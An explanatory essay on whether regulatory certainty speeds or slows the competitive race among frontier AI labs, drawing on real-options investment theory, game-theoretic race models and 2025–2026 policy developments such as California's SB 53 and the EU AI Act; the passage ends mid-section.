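# Regulatory certainty and the race between frontier AI labs

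## What regulatory certainty is and how it could affect the race

Regulatory certainty is how well a firm can predict the rules it will face. The phrase is common in debates about frontier labs, the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* asks the US Congress for rules that provide "both robust safeguards and regulatory certainty". People who study the industry disagree about whether such certainty would lead the labs to invest and compete faster or let each of them take more care without falling behind the others.

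### Why competing labs may take too little care

Careful development takes a lab time and money, because staff must test a model for dangerous abilities, guard it against theft and misuse, and sometimes hold back a release or abandon a product. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, described how competition can reduce this effort even when every company would prefer to maintain it. Suppose several labs are building similar systems, and coming first is worth more than coming second. One lab cuts some of its testing and gains a few weeks. Its rivals now expect to place lower, so they cut testing too. The labs finish in roughly the same order as if none had cut testing, but all of them have built riskier systems. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which everyone would do better if all cooperated, yet each expects to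 gain by not cooperating.

Race dynamics is the usual name for this pressure to move faster, or spend less on safety, because rivals may do so. It grows when a lab's risks fall partly on others. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled labs that would all lose their stakes if any one of them caused a catastrophe. A lab that speeds up keeps the whole benefit of arriving earlier but counts only its own share of the danger it adds. Askell and colleagues point out that customers are poorly placed to correct this, since they cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, and many of the people a failure would hurt are not customers.

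The argument assumes that coming first brings at least a moderate advantage. Askell and colleagues grant that this may be false, since a latecomer can copy the leader's research, learn from the leader's market, and act under more regulatory certainty. They also ask why drug companies, which also benefit from speed, do not race to the bottom on safety. The explanation they find most plausible is that regulation, liability law and market pressure have together raised the "bottom" to a level the public accepts. For AI, the equivalent would be a safety floor, a minimum standard that every covered developer must meet.

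### The five parts of certainty

A firm can be uncertain about what rules will require, when they will apply, how officials will enforce them, how long they will last and which competitors they will bind. A rule can be clear on one of these points and unclear on another.

The most familiar part of regulatory certainty is content, meaning what the rules require. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report incidents, and secure them against attack. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules from the Washington think tank CSIS, criticizes all four duties as broadly worded, with no detail on how to comply. European legislators left that detail to a voluntary Code of Practice. A lab could therefore be certain that it had to assess risks without knowing which assessment would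 satisfy a regulator.

The AI Act's deadlines have also changed. Its requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems inside other products. The European Commission published its proposal in November 2025, and according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the change took legal effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. For most of the time between the proposal and the change, companies had two possible sets of dates to plan for. These rules concern uses of AI more than frontier models as such, but any developer can learn from them that a statutory deadline may move.

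A company may read a rule correctly and still misjudge whom the regulator will pursue. The legal scholar Raskolnikov, whose work with Scott Baker is the subject of Columbia Law School's *Companies Dislike Uncertainty, Now We Know Why*, distinguishes vague law from the wide discretion of the officials who apply it. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, is clear about deadlines but not about enforcement. The companies are to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). But the Accord sets no penalties, as Gan notes, so signatories cannot tell from it what would happen if they missed a deadline.

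In the United States, durability is perhaps the weakest part of regulatory certainty. California, New York and Illinois have approved laws on frontier models. But according to CSIS, a December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House recommended that federal law preempt, or override, existing and future state AI bills. Doubt about whether a rule will last can weaken it while it is still in force. According to *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment* (Fabrizio, 2013), a study of renewable energy in the US electricity industry, firms that expect a policy to change may respond to it differently and so make it less effective.

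A rule's coverage, meaning which competitors it binds, can be quite precise. The California law (AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers of such models whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding year. The state's Department of Technology must review these definitions every year and consider, among other things, whether a developer could tell before training begins that the law would apply to it. The yearly review makes the definitions more accurate but less durable. The European threshold for the strictest duties is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, and officials can also designate smaller models. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that, in May 2026, three models were above the Californian threshold and around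 fifteen were between the two. Neither threshold helps a lab that worries about an unbound rival, meaning a competitor the rule doesn't cover, such as a lab in a country with no such law.

Certainty also comes in degrees. Marcus, Aragon-Correa and Pinkse (2011), in *Firms, Regulatory Uncertainty, and the Natural Environment*, describe four: a firm can make a single best forecast, put odds on several outcomes, describe the outcomes without odds, or not even describe them. They also list five ways a firm may respond: bet on the most likely rule, choose a plan that works under any rule, commit but keep a fallback, try to shape the rule itself, or wait, which is the response most discussion of uncertainty assumes.

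### Certainty and strictness

How much a rule demands is its stringency, and a strict rule may be clear or unclear, as may a lax one.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, is the nearest AI example of a strict and clear rule. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of at least $100 million. Developers would have had to be able to shut a model down completely, and operators of computing clusters would have had duties too. Its successor, SB 53, is also clear but comparatively lax. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, and must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. These duties don't limit how fast a lab trains its next model.

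Federal intervention in the summer of 2026 was strict and unclear. On 12 June the government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, two of Anthropic's most capable models. Within five weeks, according to TNW's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* (2026), it had also intervened over OpenAI's GPT-5.6, again out of fear of cyberattacks. Labs had no federal AI statute from which to predict which model officials would restrict next. The Accord of that September is lax because its commitments are voluntary, and unclear because the White House was still considering whether to turn them into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

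A firm promise not to regulate also provides certainty. In 2025 Congress considered and then dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation. If it had passed and lasted, labs could have planned on a decade without new state rules. Someone who asks for "regulatory certainty" may therefore want a demanding national standard or no national standard at all.

Critics of business lobbying have long suspected the latter. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Ten Fatal Flaws in the 'Regulatory Uncertainty' Argument*, written during the Obama administration, treats the phrase as a polite way of saying that businesses hate having to cut pollution. That is surely true of some firms, but it cannot be the full explanation. In a summary of research on China's tighter enforcement of environmental law, Marcus and colleagues report that firms "actually appreciate stringency so long as it eliminates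 uncertainty".

### How certainty might act on the race

One hypothesis is that regulatory certainty speeds the race by leading firms to invest sooner. A firm cannot easily reverse an investment in a data centre, so if it does not know what rules are coming, it may gain by waiting until it knows more. Economists call this gain the option value of waiting, and clear rules reduce it. Some evidence from outside AI fits this hypothesis. *The Macroeconomic Effects of Climate Policy Uncertainty* (Gavriilidis, Kanzig and colleagues, 2026) found that uncertainty about climate policy cut investment and research spending more in firms more exposed to climate change.

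But uncertainty can also lead firms to invest sooner. *The Dynamic Efficiency of Policy Uncertainty* (Chen, 2024) documents that when a US wind energy policy was about to expire, doubt about its renewal brought investment forward. Similarly, a business that expects stricter rules has a reason to build now, while the rules are lenient. *Regulatory Uncertainty* (Hoffmann, Trautmann and Hamprecht, 2009) found that German power companies did not necessarily postpone investment when the European carbon market was unsettled, in part because they wanted to secure competitive resources. A lab in a close race has a similar reason to invest early, to stop a rival from taking the market first. If labs are not waiting for clearer rules before they invest, such rules would release little delayed investment.

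A rival hypothesis is that certainty about a common minimum standard lets all labs be more careful. A lab can test for three months if it is confident that its competitors must do the same. A lab that slows down alone achieves much less. In Gan's model, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the safety that a common rule would bring. Clarity about antitrust law may matter too. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that the possibility of antitrust action may deter labs from working together on safety, even if their fear has no good legal basis. For a common standard to have this effect, it must be more than predictable. It must require something that labs would otherwise skip, and it must bind the rivals they worry about.

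Regulatory certainty may also matter little compared with capital, commercial prizes and international rivalry. If investors will fund any lab that looks likely to lead, clearer rules will change few decisions. In Gan's baseline case, most of the incentive to race comes from competition for commercial leadership. Audits alone don't reduce that incentive, because each lab still gains as much from speeding up. Governments can add to the pressure to race. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues against a belief he finds among policymakers worldwide, that dismantling safety oversight will bring security through AI dominance. Where that belief guides policy, fear of another country may determine how fast labs move, whether or not domestic rules are clear.

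### What "speeding the race" can mean

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "speed", which can mean spending on capability research, when models are released to the public, effort on safety, or the number of competing companies. A single rule can push these in opposite directions.

Gan divides a lab's computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research, so whatever goes to one use is unavailable to the others. If a rule delayed the release of a finished model, the chips that would have served its users could go into training the next one. The public would then see a slower race while capabilities advanced faster inside the lab. A rule aimed at pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, would have to apply to the research itself.

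Regulatory certainty could also reduce safety effort without any lab spending more on capabilities. Some safety effort may come from a threat effect, in which firms do voluntary work to head off a rule they fear. A credible promise of no regulation would remove that motive, and so would a settled and undemanding law.

The effect on the number of competitors is harder to predict. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports the worry that a complex certification process would favour OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which already have the lawyers and security teams for it, and shut out startups and open-source developers. But unclear rules favour big firms too. Marcus and colleagues observe that only a large company can bet on several regulatory outcomes at once, while a startup has to pick one. A crowded field is also not obviously safer. In Gan's model, each lab races harder when there are more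 labs, so a rule that drove companies out might slow the race while concentrating the industry.

### Why the evidence comes in pieces

No single study can settle which hypothesis is right. Few companies train frontier models, and the first binding rules on them are recent. A new law also usually changes certainty and stringency at the same time, so if labs speed up afterwards, it is hard to tell which change was responsible. Certainty is also hard to measure. *Comparing Regulatory Uncertainty with Other Policy Measures* (2022) found only a moderate correlation between an index of regulatory uncertainty and a widely used index of economic policy uncertainty, and the two rise and fall with different historical events.

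Researchers have instead used several kinds of evidence. Economic theory and formal models can isolate one cause at a time, but their results depend on their inputs, and Gan describes his numbers as a scenario, not as estimates. Experiments put real people into a race, but the race is short and artificial. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) varied only the maximum private risk that players faced and kept the competition itself constant. Statistical studies cover many firms, but most are in industries such as electricity, where the prize for arriving first is smaller. Histories of safety standards in other industries follow rules over decades. Company statements record what labs and their critics ask for, which may differ from what they would do. The most direct evidence is also the newest and covers the fewest cases. It consists of the labs'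 conduct under the first AI laws, the limits that competition law places on their agreements, and the attempt in 2026 to coordinate a slowdown.

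## Economic theory of investing before the rules are known

The claim that clear rules speed up investment rests largely on an economic theory about decisions a firm cannot undo. The theory predicts that a firm with no competitors will delay investing while the rules are unclear. It can predict the opposite for a firm that fears a rival, and an example with assumed numbers shows why.

### Why a lone firm waits

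Business schools teach that a firm should invest if the expected returns, discounted for the time they take to arrive, are at least as large as the cost. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, explains that this rule fails when a firm cannot get its money back but could invest later instead. A firm that invests today gives up the chance to learn something that would have changed its mind, and it should count the value of that chance as part of the project's cost.

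In Bernanke's (1980) *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, a firm should invest now only if the cost of delay, such as a year's lost output, exceeds the expected loss from investing too early. That loss is the probability that the next period's news will reveal the investment to be a mistake, multiplied by the size of the mistake. Because only bad news counts towards it, a firm may be better off postponing a project that looks very profitable on average. The result holds even for investors who like risk.

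Suppose that a project costs 100 and that a government will decide in a year how strictly to regulate it. The project's return, valued on the day the firm invests, is 150 under a lenient rule and 70 under a strict one. The firm considers the two equally likely and discounts the future at 10% a year. If it invests now, its expected return is 110, a profit of 10. If it waits, it will invest only under the lenient rule, so it has an even chance of making 50 a year from now. That chance is worth 22.7 today, so the firm waits. In Bernanke's terms, waiting costs the firm 2.3, because an expected gain of 25 shrinks to 22.7, but saves it 15 by avoiding an even chance of losing 30.

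The firm would do better by investing at once only if it were more than about 87% sure of the lenient rule. Waiting can also have a high value in more realistic models. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982), McDonald and Siegel calculated that a firm may do best to wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost. Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* made this option value of waiting a standard tool of economics.

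Pindyck concluded that a government that wants more investment may achieve more through stability and credibility than through tax incentives or lower interest rates. Today's case for regulatory certainty closely resembles this argument. He also admitted that it was "not at all clear how large these effects should be", and later statistical studies have tried to measure them. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the economy from the research group Epoch AI, includes an option for uncertainty about what AI investment will achieve, and its designers expect that uncertainty to slow investment. But the model has a single planner who decides for the whole of society, so no company in it can lose a market to a rival.

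### How a rival erodes the value of waiting

Pindyck noted that a firm sometimes can't delay investing, for instance when it expects a competitor to enter a market that has room for only one firm. In the example, let q be the probability that a rival takes the market during the year. Waiting is worth 22.7 × (1 − q), while investing now is still worth 10. The two are equal when q is 0.56. If the firm estimates q at 0.7, waiting is worth only 6.8, so it invests before it knows the rule.

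A firm may invest early to stop a rival from getting there first. Economists call this pre-emption, which is unrelated to the federal preemption of state law. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) studies two firms deciding when to adopt a new technology. If the first to adopt gains a large advantage, each firm wants to move just before the other. Both therefore plan to adopt earlier and earlier, until adopting first is worth no more than adopting second. This competition eliminates the extra profit that either firm could have made by waiting.

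The more a firm loses by investing second, the less the option to wait is worth. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000) describes the extreme case, in which two identical firms compete and the first to invest gets everything. Waiting is then worthless, and one of them will invest as soon as the expected profit rises above zero, which is the same rule as the business school test. *Real Options and Strategic Competition* (Boyer, Gravel and Lasserre, 2004), a survey of this research, reports a case in which a firm can rationally invest even at an expected loss.

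Uncertainty can even attract investment. *Strategic Growth Options* (Kulatilaka and Perotti, 1998) argues that investing early may help a firm grow by discouraging others from entering or by leading competitors to leave it more of the market. If that advantage is strong, greater uncertainty encourages the firm to invest, since a wider range of outcomes includes more very good ones. This fits uncertainty about the size of the AI market better than uncertainty about regulation, because the market may turn out to be ten times larger than anyone expected, while an unclear rule mostly adds ways to lose money.

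### What changes when the rule comes first

If the government announces the rule before anyone has to invest, both kinds of firm invest only if the rule is lenient, though their decisions differed when the rule was unknown.

| | Rule still unknown | Lenient rule announced | Strict rule announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone firm | Waits | Invests now | Does not invest |
| Racing firm (q above 0.56) | Invests now | Invests now | Does not invest |

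Certainty about the rule raises the lone firm's chance of investing immediately from zero to one half and lowers the racing firm's from one to one half. Over a longer period, the lone firm builds the same projects it would have built anyway, but a year sooner. The racing firm builds fewer, because it no longer commits to projects that would lose money under a strict rule.

An early announcement benefits the racing firm more than the lone firm. A firm that knows the rule before it must commit can expect to make 25, which is 2.3 more than the lone firm gets by waiting and 15 more than the racing firm gets by investing without knowing the rule. The racing firm therefore has the stronger reason to ask for certainty, even though certainty would slow it down. A lab that campaigns for clear rules may be hoping to avoid an expensive mistake, so its campaign is poor evidence that clarity would lead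 it to build faster.

These results depend on the numbers chosen, and most of all on the strict rule making the project unprofitable. If the project returned 105 under the strict rule, both firms would invest now, and announcing the rule would not change their decisions. The project must also be profitable on average. If it returned 40 under the strict rule, investing before the rule is known would lose 5 on average, so even the racing firm would wait, and news of a lenient rule would lead both firms to invest sooner.

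Bernanke points out that uncertainty which is unlikely to shrink soon has no effect on the decision to invest, since the firm would learn nothing by waiting. Suppose the firm in the example has a 30% risk each year of losing its market. It does better to wait for a rule that will arrive in two years, but not for one that will arrive in three. A government that set a date for its decision but left the content open could therefore delay investment that would otherwise have gone ahead, even though certainty about the content can encourage investment.

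### When rivals hold back together

So far q has been a fixed number, but a real rival is doing the same calculation. Suppose that two identical firms want the project and only one can have it. If they invest at the same time, one is chosen at random and the other pays nothing. If both wait, each can expect half of 22.7, or 11.4. Investing first would bring only 10, so neither has a reason to do it. But if one firm expects the other to invest now, it gains nothing by waiting, so it invests too, and each can expect just 5. Both firms would do better if both waited, but either outcome is possible. With a third firm, each firm's expected gain from waiting would fall to 7.6, so any of them would do better by investing first and getting 10.

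Weeds finds a similar pair of outcomes in a fuller model, where two firms compete for a patent whose value keeps changing. When one firm starts its research, the other has to start sooner than it otherwise would. Both may therefore hold back for fear of setting off a race, even longer than a lone firm would. She compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack for most of the course until one breaks away and the sprint begins. Both firms are more likely to delay when the patent's value is more volatile and when research takes longer to succeed, because a head start is then less decisive.

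If unclear rules were part of the reason competing firms were all holding back, clear rules would start a race to invest. Whether certainty slows investment therefore depends on both competition and whether the firms are already racing.

Boyer and colleagues suggest that firms in young industries usually race to invest. A firm that has not yet built anything has no profits to protect, so the threat of a costly race does not restrain it, and racing is the only stable outcome. Once both firms are established, they may tacitly hold back to protect their existing profits, most efficiently if they are the same size. Frontier labs now have large businesses to protect, which ought to favour restraint. But a new generation of models can quickly make the previous one obsolete, so a lab's profits may be safe only while it keeps investing.

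### Why unclear rules may delay safety spending

A lab that builds a safety programme before the rules are clear may build the wrong one. Suppose a testing programme costs 10, with an even chance that the regulator will reject it and demand a different one at the same price. Starting now will cost 14.5 on average in today's money, compared with 9.1 for starting in a year. The lab saves about 5.5 by waiting, so it will test in the meantime only if it values a year of testing at more than that.

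Competition discourages this delay less than it discourages delay in building a data centre. A rival can take a lab's customers, but the lab can still test its own models later. Being first to test well may also bring little advantage because, as Askell and colleagues noted, customers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is. A lab racing under unclear rules may therefore have reason to invest in computing sooner and postpone its safety work. A clear and demanding rule could reverse both decisions. A clear but undemanding rule would also end the lab's wait, but perhaps only by showing that the lab never needed the safety programme.

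The argument applies best to spending meant mainly for compliance, such as certified tests, audits and paperwork in a prescribed form. Protecting models from theft and researching how to detect dangerous behaviour are useful under almost any rule. Much of the cost of safety work is also salaries, which a lab can stop paying, although Pindyck counts the cost of hiring and training people as partly irreversible. Some labs may also do extra safety work in case the eventual rule is strict. It is therefore an open question in theory whether uncertainty reduces safety spending overall.

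### The rush to finish before a rule applies

The rule in the example applies equally to projects built before and after the announcement. Some rules exempt existing projects. If this one did, an early project would return 150 whatever the government decided, and even the lone firm would invest at once.

Hurrying usually costs something, though. Suppose the firm must spend 130 to finish before the rule applies, compared with 100 if it takes its time, so a rushed project earns 20. While the two rules remain equally likely, waiting is worth 22.7, so the firm doesn't rush. If the government announces that the rule will be strict, waiting becomes worthless, and the firm pays the extra 30 to finish early. Here certainty about a strict rule speeds up investment, at least until the deadline, after which the firm has nothing left to build. The wind developers Chen studied faced a similar choice,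 but they were hurrying to get a subsidy before it expired.

For AI labs, the incentive to hurry would depend largely on what the exemption covered. An exemption for models released before a certain date would give labs a reason to release early, perhaps with less testing, while one for models already in training would give them a reason to start large training runs. An exemption that expired after a year would create a weaker incentive than a permanent one, and a rule that applied from the same day to every model in use would create little incentive at all. A lab would also have less reason to pay extra for speed if it thought the deadline might slip, as the European Union's deadline for high-risk systems did in July 2026.

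### How the fear of a rule can produce safety work

In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) theorize that firms facing the threat of a law can prevent it by acting voluntarily, because consumers who want the law must bear the cost of campaigning for it. Suppose a law would be worth 30 to consumers and would cost them 20 to win. If firms volunteer measures worth 11 to those consumers, the law would add only 19, which is less than the campaign would cost. Data on toxic chemicals give the theory some support. The paper treats rising membership of conservation groups as a sign of a growing threat of regulation, and finds that this threat led firms to release less.

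When regulation is possible but not certain, firms restrain themselves voluntarily because they think their conduct will affect whether a law passes. A credible promise not to regulate removes this motive, and so does certainty that a law is coming. If a legislature will pass the law whatever firms do, they gain nothing from voluntary restraint, although they may start early on work that the law will require.

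Certainty about what would trigger regulation should strengthen the threat effect. If a government announced exactly which conduct would lead it to regulate, a firm would know what its restraint would achieve. A firm facing a vague threat has to guess, and may conclude that no realistic amount of effort would prevent regulation.

But firms may also adopt voluntary measures when they don't feel threatened. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) considers agreements in which a government offers firms modest help and good publicity if they meet environmental goals. Governments may turn to such agreements as weak substitutes when political opposition has made an environmental tax impossible. The companies may have signed the White House Accord of September 2026 to keep binding rules away, or the administration may have chosen it because binding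 rules were never likely.

### Do frontier labs fit the racing case?

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with remarks by the chief executives of two leading labs at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better, but doubted that anyone could enforce it. If both meant what they said, competition is making their labs move faster than they would alone. But such statements are easy to make, and each executive could expect that nobody would test his soon.

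It is less clear that a lab that falls behind loses everything. Suppose the firm in the example is certain a rival will overtake it during the year. It should still wait if it would keep more than 44% of the profit by coming second. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, shows that even a tiny head start can decide a race under some conditions, and that the outcome depends heavily on whether followers can leapfrog the leader. The leading AI labs have repeatedly overtaken one another, which suggests that a lab can survive a year's delay. Survival may be harder if AI systems begin to speed up AI research, because a small lead could then grow instead of shrinking.

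Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that once a race is under way, even fear of a catastrophe, as opposed to regulation, gives labs no reason to wait. A company that delays an ordinary risky investment avoids the loss if the investment fails. A lab that delays dangerous AI remains exposed, because a disaster caused by its rival would harm it just as badly. The lab counts that harm whether it deploys or waits, so the harm cancels out of the decision, however large it is. Tan concludes that rational competitors may deploy a system even when they expect it to do more harm than good.

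Fudenberg and Koh reach a more hopeful result from a similar starting point. In their model, when the danger is high relative to the profit from further progress, each firm prefers to stop if the other stops too. The two papers differ mainly over what a rival does when a lab slows down. Tan assumes that the rival will keep going and that the loser gets almost nothing, which seems too pessimistic for a contest in which the lead keeps changing hands. Fudenberg and Koh show that a rival may slow down too if it can see the slowdown soon enough, but that both may race forever if it takes too long to find out. Their mechanism would be fragile in practice because rivals can't see much of a lab's progress. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models this by having competitors observe a lab's internal capabilities only after a delay.

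A simpler explanation for why labs invest before they know the rules is that they would gain little by waiting. The reporting duties in California's SB 53 are unlikely to make a profitable model unprofitable. An order like the export control directive of June 2026 might, but a lab that paused its investment could not count on learning when the next one would come. American rules may also remain in dispute for years, in which case Bernanke's point about lasting uncertainty applies.

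Investment in data centres is partly reversible. Pindyck notes that the owner of a steel plant can sell it only to another steel company, which will pay little if demand for steel has fallen. A rule that hurt the whole AI industry would lower the value of every data centre in the same way. But if the rule restricted only the training of new frontier models, their owners could still use the same chips to serve customers.

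Some labs may ignore unclear rules and build quickly because they fear their rivals, and others because the rules pose little threat to them. The two kinds look the same from the outside, but they would respond differently to an announcement. A firm rule that made some projects unprofitable would slow the first kind of lab, while a firm rule that cost little would not change the second kind's plans. The evidence so far fits the first explanation reasonably well, but it also fits the second, and both may be true.

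To make labs wait, a government would have to increase what they gain by waiting or reduce what they lose. It could set a near, credible date for a decision that would matter to their profits. It could also restrict their main competitors until then, so that nobody could take the market while they waited. An unrestricted rival would keep q high however clear the domestic rule was. Tan also proposes making labs privately liable for unsafe deployment and having the winner share the prize.

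Labs themselves can also reduce the cost of waiting. In the example, a racing firm certain to lose its market if it waited would pay up to 12.7 to guarantee its place for a year. Buying land and reserving electricity, without yet ordering the chips, may work similarly for a lab. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, analyses a comparable middle course for companies that use AI, in which a company runs a small trial, learns from it, and postpones full deployment until it knows how the technology has developed.

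These customers may fit the waiting case better than any other part of the AI economy. Tewari's model leaves out competition between firms and concerns uncertainty about technical progress, but the same reasoning applies to a hospital or bank that doesn't know which uses of AI its regulator will allow. If enough customers are holding back for that reason, clear rules would bring the labs more revenue, which they could spend on the race. Regulatory certainty could then speed up frontier development even if the labs themselves had never waited for it.

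## Models of a race with a common safety floor

A lab decides how much care to take as well as when to invest, and the best level of care may depend on how careful its rivals are. Models from game theory, the mathematics of such decisions, support the idea that a common safety floor can let labs take more care. But in these models some rules, including some that are perfectly clear, change nothing or make AI less safe.

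### Two labs and a fine

Suppose that two labs each choose to be careful or careless. The table gives lab A's payoff first and lab B's second.

| | B is careful | B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A is careless | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each lab does better by being careless, whatever the other lab does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival is careful, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival is careless. Both labs are therefore careless and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both were careful. Economists call this simple form of the collective action problem a prisoner's dilemma.

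If a rule now requires care, and a careless lab pays a fine f with probability p, carelessness costs the lab pf on average. Carelessness gains the lab exactly 1, so care becomes its best choice once pf exceeds 1. A fine of 5 is enough if the regulator catches one offender in four, but not if it catches one in ten. Under the weaker enforcement, both labs may understand the rule perfectly and still break it. *Trust or Check* (2026) reaches a similar result in a model of repeated dealings between AI developers and their users, where weak enforcement allows unsafe strategies to persist or even dominate.

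Certainty about enforcement can help or hurt safety, because labs respond to the level of enforcement they expect, and clarity can raise or lower that expectation. Suppose the fine is 5 and the labs think the regulator is equally likely to catch one offender in ten or four in ten. The expected fine is 1.25, so both labs are careful. If the regulator then admits that it can catch only one in ten, the expected fine falls to 0.5 and both become careless. If the two equally likely rates were instead one in twenty and one in four, the expected fine would be 0.75 and both labs would be careless. Learning that the higher rate was right would raise the expected fine to 1.25 and make both careful.

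### When a promise of care is enough

In a prisoner's dilemma, a lab that knows its rival will be careful still gains by being careless. The hypothesis that certainty about rivals lets labs take more care therefore requires different payoffs. Suppose a careless lab gets only 2.5 against a careful rival, instead of 4, perhaps because it would lose part of what it won in an accident. A lab now does better by being careful if its rival is careful, and it will choose care if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will too. Economists call this an assurance game. A rule can get both labs to take care with a small fine or none, as long as each believes that the other will comply. Demis Hassabis described an assurance game when he said that he would support a pause if every competitor paused.

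Whether a lab would pause if its rival did depends partly on how much the loser of a race keeps. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models a race between two countries. A country that races and wins avoids catastrophe 85% of the time, and the loser keeps a share of the prize if the race ends safely. Suppose the two are evenly matched and racing guarantees victory over a country that pauses. Then pausing is the best reply to a pause if the loser keeps more than 70% of the prize. If the loser keeps less, each country would race even if it were sure the other had paused, so only a penalty would stop it.

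The two games also differ in what happens when a rule binds only one lab. In the prisoner's dilemma, an expected fine of 2 on lab A alone makes A careful while B stays careless, so A's payoff falls from 2 to 1 and B's rises from 2 to 4. A then has good reason to oppose the rule or leave the jurisdiction. Askell and colleagues warn that AI companies can generally relocate easily, so national regulation might lead countries to compete for them with laxer rules. An unbound rival is a much smaller problem in the assurance game, where binding A is enough to make both labs careful. Once B can see that A must be careful, B earns 3 from care and only 2.5 from carelessness.

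### How much labs know about one another

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models labs that can differ in capability and in how careful they are. Each lab has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the lab with the highest score builds the AI first. When μ is large, cutting corners adds little to a lab's score compared with capability. The winner's safety level is the probability that its project succeeds. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the others, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. So e, which the paper calls enmity, measures how much labs mind losing, and if e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

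Labs may take more risks when they know more about who is ahead. In a race between two labs with e = 1 and μ = 2, both choose full safety if neither knows any capability, even its own, and the risk of disaster is zero. The risk rises to 33% if each lab knows only its own capability, and to 42% if each knows both.

A lab that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's expects to win half the time. It would therefore often suffer the consequences of cutting corners, and that risk just outweighs the better chance of winning. A lab that knows it is weak will probably lose anyway, so it gives up little by cutting corners. When everyone can see who is ahead, the leader reduces its safety until the runner-up no longer gains by overtaking it. If its lead in capability is 0.3, it settles on a safety level of only 0.3.

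When skill counts for little and labs don't much mind losing, the order can change, and the race can be safer if all capabilities are public than if each lab knows only its own. It is still safest if no lab knows any capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that labs with high capability or enmity should keep what they know secret, but add that secrecy may undermine the trust an agreement needs.

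This information is about rivals' capabilities, not the rules, so the result doesn't count against regulatory certainty, but it does affect how a government should provide that certainty. A law that made labs publish their test results would show each lab that its competitors were complying, but might also show how close they were in capability. Confidential reports to a regulator could provide the same assurance without speeding up the race, if the labs trusted the regulator to act on them.

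The model has no regulator, but a safety floor is easy to add. Suppose that capabilities are public and both labs must choose a safety level of at least 0.5. Because the runner-up can't go below 0.5, a leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a level of 0.8, more than the rule requires, and still wins. Averaged over all possible leads, the floor reduces the risk of disaster from 42% to 11%.

If the same floor binds only the leader, the winning project is less safe than it would have been with no rule. The leader can't go below 0.5, so the runner-up wins by choosing a safety level just under 0.2. Without the rule, the leader would have won at 0.3. Binding only the most responsible or most visible lab may therefore be worse than binding nobody, if a close competitor is free to take fewer precautions.

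More competitors usually make the race more dangerous. When labs have no information about capabilities, adding a third lab raises the risk in the example from zero to 33%, and having five raises it to 60%. The pattern doesn't hold when labs know only their own capabilities and skill matters a lot, because only weak labs then take risks, and a weak lab is less likely to win in a larger field.

Labs can also reduce enmity by agreeing to share the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by every lab to donate part of any enormous profit to good causes. If each lab pledges half and values donated money at 60% of money it keeps, the gap between winning and losing shrinks, effective enmity falls from 1 to 0.625, and the risk with public capabilities falls from 42% to 28%. The pledge takes effect only if all competitors sign, so no lab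 has to give away profits alone. Bova and colleagues find that firms rarely want to withdraw after learning who is ahead, although a company with that much money might be hard to hold to its pledge.

Every lab in these models makes a single choice about safety. Real labs can slow down or speed up as they learn what others are doing. Other models, such as *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, represent this by letting firms choose their speed at every moment.

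### When regulation helps and when it goes too far

A floor that makes every lab safer may still do more harm than good. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models firms that imitate their more successful competitors. A firm that ignores safety saves money and develops faster, but risks a setback that wipes out its gains. The effect of regulation depends on the size of that risk.

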